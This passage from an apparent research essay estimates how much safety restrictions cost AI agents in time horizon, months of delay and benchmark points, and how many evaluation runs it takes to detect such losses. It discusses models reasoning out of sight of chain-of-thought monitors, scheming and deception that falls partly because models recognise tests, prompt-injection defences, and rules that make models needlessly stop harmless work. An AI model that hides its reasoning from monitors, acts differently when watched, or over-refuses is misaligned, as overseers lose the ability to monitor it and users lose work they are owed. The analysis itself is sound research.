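The logarithm is the number of doublings that the restriction undoes. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues report, a 10% shorter horizon is a delay of about 0.55 months, or 17 days, and a halved horizon is a delay of 3.6 months. An intervention that lengthened the horizon by 10% would have a negative delay of about half a month. Two restrictions that each shorten the horizon by 10% cause a total delay of about 1.1 months, as long as neither makes the other worse.

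According to Cotra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Halving a model's horizon would set its developer back by more than that.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which varies with the period and the kind of work. For cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

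| Doubling time | Source | Delay if the horizon is 10% shorter | 25% shorter | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's previous suite, models since 2024 | 0.4 months | 1.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 0.55 months | 1.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 4.7 months | UK AISI, cyber tasks at 80% success | 0.7 months | 2.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 7 months | METR's original paper | 1.1 months | 2.9 months | 7 months |

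When time horizons double faster, the same proportional loss of horizon sets the restricted model back by fewer months. A developer should therefore report the ratio between the restricted and unrestricted horizons first, and state the doubling time next to any figure in months.

Doubling times can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Three months later the estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that faster trend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon on METR's suite would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative.

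The formula gives the restricted model's current lag behind the unrestricted trend. The lag stays the same only if the ratio does, and the ratio would change if the restriction added a new kind of error. In the earlier example of one new fatal error per 1,000 minutes of human work, the lag would be 4.6 months for an agent that starts with a 700-minute horizon and 13 months for one that starts with a 7,000-minute horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, unrestricted models would take only a year to get from 700 minutes to 7,000.

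### The same restriction in benchmark points

The table uses Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve, which has a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, to illustrate how a shorter horizon would affect results on ordinary benchmarks. It assumes that a restriction shortens the horizon without changing the curve's slope.

| Length of the benchmark's tasks | Success rate before | Points lost if the horizon is 10% shorter | Points lost if it halves |
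|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 15 minutes | 90.9% | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 hours | 66.8% | 1.8 | 12.7 |
| 8 hours | 40.8% | 2.0 | 12.1 |

A restriction that halved the horizon would lower the score on the nearly saturated one-minute benchmark from 98.8% to 97.9%, a drop many developers would call negligible. The same restriction would lower the score on two-hour tasks by 13 percentage points, which few would ignore.

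Benchmark points are hard to interpret because a point near the top of the scale represents much more ability than a point in the middle. With Opus 4.5's slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fall from 50% to 49% equals about eight days of progress in time horizon. A fall from 90% to 89% equals about three weeks, and one from 98% to 97% equals nearly three months.

These rates hold only if the benchmark's tasks resemble METR's and the restriction has made the model worse in general. When the benchmark score is near 100%, a few broken tasks could also account for a large share of the remaining failures.

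I would rather a developer deciding whether to adopt a training restriction had the horizon ratio, because it applies to the long tasks that customers want agents to do. The delay shows how far the developer would fall behind its rivals.

 Points remain useful for finding out which skill a restriction has damaged, and short benchmarks are much cheaper to run.

### A limit on reasoning, measured in minutes

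Researchers have already measured one limit on how models work as a time horizon. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a task models can do without written reasoning, also called a chain of thought or CoT. The concern was safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't see thinking it doesn't write down.

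The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that included maths, coding, knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and limits on the output format to stop the models from writing out reasoning before answering. Some of the times humans take on the tasks came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The researchers then fitted the same kind of curve as METR did.

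GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. Horizons without written reasoning had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. As a check, the researchers also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve it. By that measure, the doubling time was 437 days.

To work out how much the time horizon shrinks without reasoning, we would also need the horizon for the same models on the same questions with reasoning allowed, which the study doesn't give. Dividing METR's horizons of many hours by three minutes would mix up the effect of reasoning with the difference between the tasks.

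The growth rates are somewhat easier to compare. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days for models without written reasoning with the 182 days that METR's researchers reported for agents that can reason in writing. If both rates held, the ratio between the two horizons would double about once a year, and models without written reasoning would fall another six months behind every year.

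The study also restricted models that had already learned to reason in writing. A model trained from the start to work without written reasoning might do better, so even a proper ratio from this kind of test would probably overstate the cost of a training restriction. Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on what models can do without writing out their reasoning, partly because reasoning models are unfamiliar with having to answer immediately.

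A follow-up from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, shows that time horizons, like benchmark scores, can saturate. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which had too few tasks long enough to make it fail. Its fitted horizon on the short-answer benchmarks was 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the length of the longest tasks.

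To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the saturated benchmarks, it fell to nine minutes. They think the true horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and give a range of eight minutes to an hour, which is too wide to detect a halved horizon.

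### Forecasting the cost from small models

Developers would like to know how much a restriction will shorten a model's time horizon before they spend a full training budget. They could train small models with and without the restriction, measure the fatal error rate of each, and assume the ratio of the two rates will be the same for a large model.

Suppose the restriction raises a small model's fatal errors from 40 to 44 per thousand steps, a ratio of 1.1, and the developer expects the unrestricted large model to have a horizon of 30 hours. If the hazard is constant and the tasks are equally hard, the restricted large model's horizon would be 30/1.1, or about 27.3 hours, and the delay would be half a month. Repeated runs on METR's tasks suggest that multiplying the error rate shortens the horizon by less than this. With that adjustment, the horizon would be about 28.3 hours and the delay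 0.3 months.

The forecast fails badly if the restriction adds new errors, like the needless refusals described earlier. If it adds one error per thousand steps, the forecast based on the small model would be a 2.4% shorter horizon, but the horizon of a large model that otherwise makes one fatal error per thousand steps would fall by half.

Testing several sizes of model would help. The table gives fatal errors per thousand steps for two hypothetical restrictions.

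| Model | No restriction | Restriction that multiplies errors by 1.1 | Restriction that adds one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 44 | 41 |
| Medium | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Larger | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Full scale (forecast) | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |

A developer who tested only the model with 10 errors couldn't tell the two restrictions apart, although one would shorten the full-scale model's horizon by 9% and the other by 50%. Comparing the smaller models shows which pattern applies, if the measurements are precise enough.

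The ratio could also change because large models have abilities that small ones lack. If a restriction stops models from learning to catch their own mistakes, that loss won't appear in a small model that wouldn't have learned to do so anyway. Small models also fail most long tasks with or without the restriction, so researchers can't use them to test whether it makes a model forget instructions over hundreds of steps.

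Finally, the cost of a restriction may grow if developers come to rely more on the method it restricts. Ward and colleagues find, for example, that the growth rates with and without written reasoning separated only after GPT-4, because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning. Data from models up to GPT-4 would have given little reason to expect the cost of forbidding it to grow. The cost of restricting outcome-based reinforcement learning could grow in the same way if that training supplies more of each new model's ability.

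METR's tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, which would make a direct comparison of the small models' horizons hard to interpret. Error rates avoid this problem, as do the estimates of general ability that Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting in such cases.

### Where a single ratio misleads

Halving a model's time horizon doesn't halve its value. On Opus 4.5's curve, a customer with only 15-minute tasks would lose about 6% of their successful runs, and a customer with only eight-hour tasks would lose about 30%. The second loss may be smaller if people can divide the long tasks into short pieces and check each one. A developer that knows what its customers use the model for can weight the change in success rate at each task length by the value of those tasks. The ratio of horizons is more useful when the developer doesn't know this, or expects customers to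 move on to longer tasks.

For work that needs a success rate of 98% or more, the change in the 50% horizon can badly understate the harm a restriction does. Suppose a restriction makes an agent fail an extra 1% of tasks of every length, for instance by misreading the request at the start. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would shrink by less than 3%, but its 98% horizon would fall from about two minutes to 47 seconds. If the extra failures affected 2% of tasks, the 50% horizon would shrink by only 5%, a delay of about eight days, but the agent would not succeed 98% of the time on even the shortest tasks.

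The two-minute figure is uncertain because it depends on the form of the curve at very short task lengths. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if ordinary progress moves these horizons together, a restriction needn't. Customers who need very high reliability would learn more from the failure rate on tasks like their own.

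A restriction may also reduce performance on one kind of task but not on others. GPT-6 Astra's time horizons without written reasoning ranged from 15 seconds on a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in an agent's actions. The same change can also help in one area and hurt in another. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 100 to Astra's prompts raised its score by 9.5 points on competition maths and lowered it by 10.4 points on numerical questions about scheming, so an average of the two results would show almost no effect.

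Developers should therefore calculate a ratio for each domain that has enough tasks, and convert it to a delay using that domain's doubling time. At UK AISI's rate, a halved horizon in cybersecurity would be a delay of 4.7 months, regardless of how the model's other skills had changed.

Refusals also need separate treatment. If a restricted version of Opus 4.5 refused 5% of tasks at the start and was otherwise unchanged, its 50% horizon would be 13% shorter, a delay of 0.7 months. An agent that made more mistakes could have the same figures. But a user sees a refusal at once and can rephrase the request, whereas they may not discover a mistake until after hours of work.

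The training is also meant to produce some refusals. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained to refuse hacking requests could have a shorter measured horizon. The developer could report the share of tasks that each model refused, along with two horizon ratios, one that counts refusals as failures and one that covers only the tasks neither model refused. The second ratio could still mislead if the refused tasks were unusually hard, because excluding them would lengthen both horizons and might hide damage to the skills they required.

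## How many runs it takes to detect a small loss

A developer comparing a restricted model with an unrestricted one can mistake random variation for a loss, or miss a real loss. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of the first mistake when the models are equally good (the 5% significance level). They also usually aim for 80% statistical power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of a stated size.

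Much of the current statistical advice on testing language models goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applied textbook statistics to benchmarks. The paper recommends reporting error margins, allowing for groups of related questions, comparing two models question by question, and working out beforehand how many questions a test needs.

### Graded steps, short tasks and long tasks

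The standard formula for comparing two success rates, at the 5% level with 80% power, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here n is the number of runs each model needs, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures how much single results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the success rates, detecting a loss half as large takes about four times as many runs.

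In the running example, a restriction lowers step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.8%. If the developer grades individual steps, n is 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 steps per model. The developer could instead grade only each task's final result, where one bad step makes the task fail.

| Steps in each task | Success rates | Tasks per model | Steps per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every step graded) | 99.9% and 99.8% | 23,500 | 23,500 |
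| 10 | 99.0% and 98.0% | 2,360 | 23,600 |
| 100 | 90.5% and 81.9% | 248 | 24,800 |
| 500 | 60.6% and 36.8% | 65 | 32,500 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% and 13.5% | 51 | 51,000 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% and 1.8% | 78 | 156,000 |

With 500-step tasks, the developer needs to grade only 65 results per model instead of 23,500, but the models do at least as much work. Each model's 32,500 steps include those it takes after ruining a task. If every attempt stopped at its first fatal error, the total would be about 23,000 steps, almost the same as for single steps or ten-step tasks.

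The totals are similar because the evidence comes from the number of fatal errors, which doesn't depend on how the developer divides the steps into tasks. In 23,500 steps, the unrestricted model makes about 24 fatal errors and the restricted one about 47. Longer tasks therefore reduce the amount of grading but not the computation. That reduction can be valuable, since a program can often check whether finished software works, while judging a single step may take an expert. Beyond about a thousand steps per task, the number of tasks needed starts to rise as well, because both models fail most of the time.

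Doubling the error rate is a large change. If a restriction makes errors only 10% more common, from 1.0 to 1.1 per thousand steps, the developer needs about 1.65 million graded steps per model, or 4,300 tasks of 500 steps, to detect the difference. By the simple formula, that restriction would shorten the time horizon by 9%, which amounts to a delay of half a month.

### Why real evaluations need more runs

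These figures assume that every run is an independent test on a new task. Most agent benchmarks have at most a few hundred tasks, so developers repeat them, and repeated runs of a task tend to agree. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question six times makes a model's average score as precise as asking 2.25 times as many different questions once each. Even unlimited repeats would only match the precision of three times as many questions. Repeats would help even less if the agent solved each task either nearly always or nearly never.

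Tasks can also resemble each other, which makes a score less certain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, was three times as large as it would have been for unrelated questions, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

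In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary by chance. They ran each of 12 coding agent setups ten times on all 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the models were set to always choose the most likely word.

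They calculate that detecting a difference of two points takes nine full passes through the benchmark per agent, and a difference of one point takes 36. That is 18,000 attempts, or about 560,000 tool calls at the study's average of 31 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $3.26 per task for agents on this benchmark, so 18,000 attempts would cost about $59,000 for each model. Even then, the developer would know only that one model was worse on these 500 tasks. To conclude that it was worse on software problems in general, the developer would also have to account for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes.

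Results also depend on the computing environment. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly served to prevent crashes, and scores varied no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, it let the agent solve problems it otherwise couldn't, for instance by installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on 227 SWE-bench problems, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

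Extra runs won't remove a difference of this kind if the two models run on different machines. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the setups are documented and match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though they didn't measure this formally. A developer should therefore run both models on the same kind of machine and during the same hours.

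Testing agents on identical machines may still favor some of them. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing standard data-analysis tools and run out of memory when the limit is tight, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves. A safety intervention that changed the approach an agent tends to take could therefore change its score under one memory limit but not another.

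Scoring software is another source of error. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, the model's score on school maths problems rose from 23% to 57%. Infrastructure can also prevent some tasks from running. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If two models miss different tasks, their scores are no longer comparable.

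More runs also can't show whether a training method caused a difference between two models. Singh compared two methods of shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run. Both methods use a sample of text, and in five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher. Safety training involves random choices too. If these choices typically move a model's score by one point, the difference between one restricted and one unrestricted model will typically be off by 1.4 points, however often the developer tests them.

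### Running both models on the same tasks

The easiest improvement is to give both models the same tasks and compare their results task by task. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both models solve or both fail. Suppose that only the unrestricted model solves 40 tasks and only the restricted model solves 20. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 60 tasks, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would be rare. The number of tasks a developer needs depends on how often the models' results differ, which happens less often when the models are similar.

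Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that pairing typically halves the variance of the difference between them, which halves the number of tasks needed. Singh studied compressed models, which are much more like their originals than most paired models are like each other, and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark, and 4.2 overall. A restricted model and its unrestricted twin may resemble Singh's pairs more than Wang's, depending on how much the restriction changes training.

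Miller estimates that a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The example's assumptions actually give 727 questions, because they imply that pairing halves the variance, while the calculation reduces it by only a third. The estimate assumes that a model's score on each question has no randomness, so testing agents would require more tasks or several runs of each.

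Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, where two models are tested on the same tasks, than when measuring one model. The tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for a closely related one, so pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of tasks. The remaining noise comes mainly from randomness in individual runs, which averaging over repeats reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang finds that the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

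Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model partway through training). With one run per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints of each model raised it to 3.5 standard errors. In this comparison, uncertainty from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth as large as uncertainty from randomness in the answers, so running each task many times would have been worthwhile.

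A paired test with enough questions can detect very small losses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested compressed language models on more than 20,000 questions. They detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points in one model, although it was significant under only two of their three ways of combining the benchmarks. When they reran the test on an unchanged model, the result differed on 1.3% of questions. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%, without making the model significantly worse. Differences on individual tasks are therefore evidence of damage only if they mostly go in one direction.

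### Choosing the tasks

If a restriction multiplies existing errors, tasks that the unrestricted model solves about half the time give the most information. Suppose errors double, so that a success rate of p becomes p². By the two-proportion formula, the developer needs 97 tasks per model if the unrestricted model solves each task 10% of the time, 55 at 50%, 237 at 90%, and about 2,360 at 99%.

An agent that scores 50% on a benchmark may have an even chance of success on only a few of its tasks. For the earlier agent, which had an even chance on only 10% of the tasks, doubling the errors lowers the score from 50% to 47.5%. The number of tasks needed to detect this drop depends heavily on the design of the experiment.

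| Design, with one run per task | Tasks per model |
|---|---|
| Separate random tasks for each model | 6,270 |
| The same random tasks for both models | 620 |
| The same tasks, limited to those with an even chance | 55 |

To find the tasks in the last row, the developer first has to run the unrestricted model several times on a larger set of tasks. It should then do new runs of both models on the chosen tasks. Some tasks will have met the criterion by luck, so reusing the first results would bias the unrestricted model's score.

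Two studies shrank a test by choosing which tasks to keep. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and new agents still ranked in nearly the same order. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed those where the result never changed. This nearly halved the test but kept 86% and 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original.

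Selecting tasks this way has two drawbacks. Ndzomga found that reduced sets predicted agents' full scores much less reliably than their rankings, especially with a new harness, so the loss on selected tasks can't be used as an estimate of the loss on the whole benchmark. Selection can also hide new kinds of error, which are easiest to detect on tasks that the unrestricted model always solves. If a restriction adds one fatal error per thousand steps, fewer than 20 such tasks of 500 steps would usually reveal it, compared with more than 90 tasks that the unrestricted model solves half the time. A developer who doesn't know how a restriction lowers reliability should include both kinds of task.

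Checking results at fixed points during a task helps when the whole task is too long. In the table of task lengths, a developer who grades 2,000-step tasks only at the end needs 78 tasks per model. If the developer can also check whether the work is still correct at the halfway point, 51 are enough, and each attempt could stop there. The checkpoint has to be a stage of the work, such as a finished database, rather than a number of tool calls, because a less accurate agent may need more calls to reach the same stage. Zhao's paired test of arithmetic chains, described earlier, used such checkpoints.

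### Testing for a loss that is too large

Most tests measure the evidence that the restricted model is worse. If there is none, the loss may be small, or the experiment may have had too few runs to detect it. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the loss is unacceptably large and measures the evidence against that assumption.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out the procedure in the form medical regulators use. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest loss that wouldn't matter in practice. The new method passes only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), which gives a version of the test for related groups of data, recommends it for a new model with benefits that its score doesn't capture, such as lower cost. This also applies to a safety intervention, since the score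 doesn't capture its benefits either.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which tested whether children with pneumonia could take less amoxicillin, with a non-inferiority margin of eight percentage points. The rate of poor outcomes differed by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The whole interval was below eight, so the researchers accepted less amoxicillin as non-inferior. With a margin of three points, the same data would not have shown non-inferiority, because the interval extends to +3.9.

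Ruling out a smaller loss takes many more test questions. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Singh calculates that a typical compressed model needs 962 questions to show that its accuracy is within three points of the original's. A two-point margin needs 2,164 questions, and a one-point margin needs 8,656. These figures assume that the two models are equally accurate, so a compressed model that is slightly worse needs more. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

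*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports tests of compressed coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of three points. After a correction for testing several models, one of the three model sizes passed easily and the other two just missed the 5% significance level.

An agent's developer should set the margin according to how much loss of time horizon it would accept. On Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve, a three-point drop in success rate corresponds to a 15% shorter horizon if it is measured on eight-hour tasks, but a horizon about 80% shorter if it is measured on one-minute tasks.

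### Horizons at 99% reliability

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than its previous suite had in total. A standard calculation gives the same figure. An agent with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect record on 300 tasks is reasonable evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. A perfect record on 30 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

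The tasks need to be diverse because failures at this level are rare and may come from unusual situations. Three hundred similar tasks could all lack the one feature that makes the agent fail in real use.

Errors in the tasks or their labels must also affect far fewer than 1% of tasks, according to METR. If 2% of tasks were impossible or wrongly graded, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

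Comparing two models at this level takes even more tasks. By the two-proportion formula, detecting a fall in success from 99% to 98% within one band of task lengths takes about 2,300 tasks per model. Pairing the models on the same tasks would help little, because both will rarely fail a task that an agent fails only 1% of the time. For work that needs very high reliability, a developer may learn more from counting fatal errors across many thousands of hours of real use, if it can identify them.

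### What "no significant degradation" on 500 tasks rules out

Suppose a developer runs both models once on the same 500 tasks and they get the same score. The table gives the largest loss that would still fall within a 95% confidence interval. The calculation uses Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve, Wang's rule that pairing halves the variance, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It assumes that the restriction shortens the horizon without changing the slope of the curve.

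| Length of the tasks | Unrestricted model's score | Largest loss still possible | Equivalent loss of time horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 1.0 point | 54% | 4.0 months |
| 15 minutes | 90.9% | 2.5 points | 30% | 1.8 months |
| 2 hours | 66.8% | 4.1 points | 21% | 1.2 months |
| 8 hours | 40.8% | 4.3 points | 21% | 1.2 months |

With two-hour or eight-hour tasks, the developer can rule out a 50% drop in the horizon but not a 20% drop. With one-minute tasks, the developer can't rule out even a 50% drop, which a test of this size would miss more than half the time.

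A report of "no significant degradation" is usually weaker evidence than an exact tie, because the restricted model may have scored lower. If the restricted model scored three points lower on the two-hour tasks, the difference would not be significant, but the confidence interval would include a loss of up to seven points, which corresponds to losing a third of the horizon. The interval would be even wider if the tasks were related.

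Running each two-hour task ten times would reduce the largest loss still possible after a tie from 4.1 points to about 1.5, if random variation in the models' answers were six times as large as the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, as in Wang's SWE-bench comparison. A 1.5-point loss would shorten the horizon by about 8%, so the developer could rule out a 10% shorter horizon. This would take 5,000 attempts per model, and the result would apply only to damage that appears in tasks about two hours long.

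## Measured costs of safety training on short benchmarks and on agent tasks

Most measurements of the performance lost to safety training come from single questions that a model answers without tools. The losses range from about one percentage point to more than thirty, depending on the model and the training data. Some agents have lost far more, but their losses were already large at the first step of a task.

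### Reasoning models trained to refuse

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models (models that write out their thinking before they answer) to refuse harmful requests. Each model went through 1,000 examples five times. One set, DirectRefusal, has a short stock thought before every refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long written reasoning. The table gives the results for the model s1.1-32B.

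| Test | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 40.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 58.6% | 51.5% | 35.4% |
| MATH500 (easier maths) | 91.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |
| Average of the three | 63.4% | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |

These tasks are short for agents. AIME contestants get an average of 12 minutes per problem. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the loss after SafeChain is just three problems, but scores also fell on the two larger tests.

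The model that s1.1-32B was built from averaged 40.8% before reasoning training. Safety training with DirectRefusal therefore lowered the average by more than reasoning training had raised it.

The share of wrong answers on MATH500 rose about sixfold, from 8.4% to 51.2%. This increase is so large that DirectRefusal more likely added a new kind of error than made the model's existing errors more frequent. If the model had learned to produce very short thoughts, it would stop reasoning too early, even on problems it used to solve easily.

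The loss in accuracy also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by eight points without making it any safer, since its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost one point, or two questions out of 198, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled what the model being trained already produced. All three models descend from the same Qwen model, so the same training can lower the scores of even closely related models by very different amounts.

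### Methods meant to reduce the loss

Researchers have since tried many ways to make models safer without hurting their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Another uses examples designed to activate what the model already knows about safety. A third uses examples with shorter reasoning and achieved a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, which is surprising because DirectRefusal's short thoughts worked so badly. Length may matter less than whether the examples contain any real reasoning.

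*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early comparison of remedies for losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to the survey, model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked best, and the remedies reduced the losses but did not quite eliminate them.

The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance and counts any rise as zero tax. Neither definition allows a negative tax. If safety training raised the scores of half of a group of models by two points and lowered the scores of the other half by two, the average tax under the *SAVeR²* definition would be one point,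 even though the average score hadn't changed.

Sun and colleagues target the interference that they hold partly responsible for the loss. During safety training, they periodically work out which changes to the parameters would most affect the model's performance on small samples of general questions. They then remove that component from each safety update. If g is the gradient of the model's loss on the general questions (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and Δθ is a small update to the parameters, then

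change in loss ≈ g · Δθ.

An update at right angles to g makes this product zero, so it leaves performance on those questions roughly unchanged. The approximation gets worse as updates get larger, and the method protects only the abilities that the sampled questions test.

In tests with two common stages of safety training, the method raised the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B. That average appears to combine four safety tests with six tests of general ability, so it doesn't show how much capability the method recovered. The general tests cover abilities such as recalling facts and following instructions in a single answer. The method would not directly protect an agent's habit of checking work it did a hundred steps earlier unless the sampled questions also required such checking.

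### Training against misaligned behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is a fairly narrow aim. Other researchers have tried to make models less inclined to deceive or resist their developers, which is closer to preventing scheming.

Tice and colleagues came close to the ideal comparison, in which models differ in only one thing. Their four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model differed only in the amount and content of the text about AI systems in their training data. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, even on questions that none of the documents had been written for. It lowered benchmark scores by at most four points, as mentioned earlier. After ordinary post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rate of misaligned choices was 9% with the added documents and 34% without them.

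Each training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so repeating the runs to see how much scores vary by chance would be expensive. The models that Tice and colleagues trained are also too small to provide much evidence about long agent tasks. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer may be able to run a cheaper test by taking a larger existing model, finishing its training with and without the documents, and comparing the two versions as agents.

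OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the share of cases in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, deception fell by a smaller proportion, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were in a test, which could explain part of the improvement.

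The announcement gives figures for behaviour but not for general ability, so they don't show the capability cost. But the rules could create a cost on long tasks. The model must assume a violation whenever it is uncertain, and must refuse and escalate if it can't comply. A model that applied these rules too readily would stop harmless work, and an agent has to judge whether they apply at every step. Needless stops would be new errors, so their full rate would compound over the task.

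The same training could also make an agent look less capable without reducing its capability. Some of the deception consisted of claiming to have finished tasks that the model had not done. An honest agent will score lower if a benchmark's grader relies on the agent's own report, but not if the grader checks the result.

### Agents trained to resist planted instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email or web page to hijack an agent that reads it. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested how training against such attacks affects small agents on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. The agents could take at most ten steps per task.

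The study compares two main training methods. StruQ uses special markers to separate a user's instructions from other text. SecAlign trains a model to prefer safe responses over responses that obey planted instructions.

| Model | Training against attacks | Valid first step | Finished before the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
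| Llama-3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The last column includes runs where the agent finished with a wrong answer, so it measures whether an agent stopped in time, not whether it succeeded.

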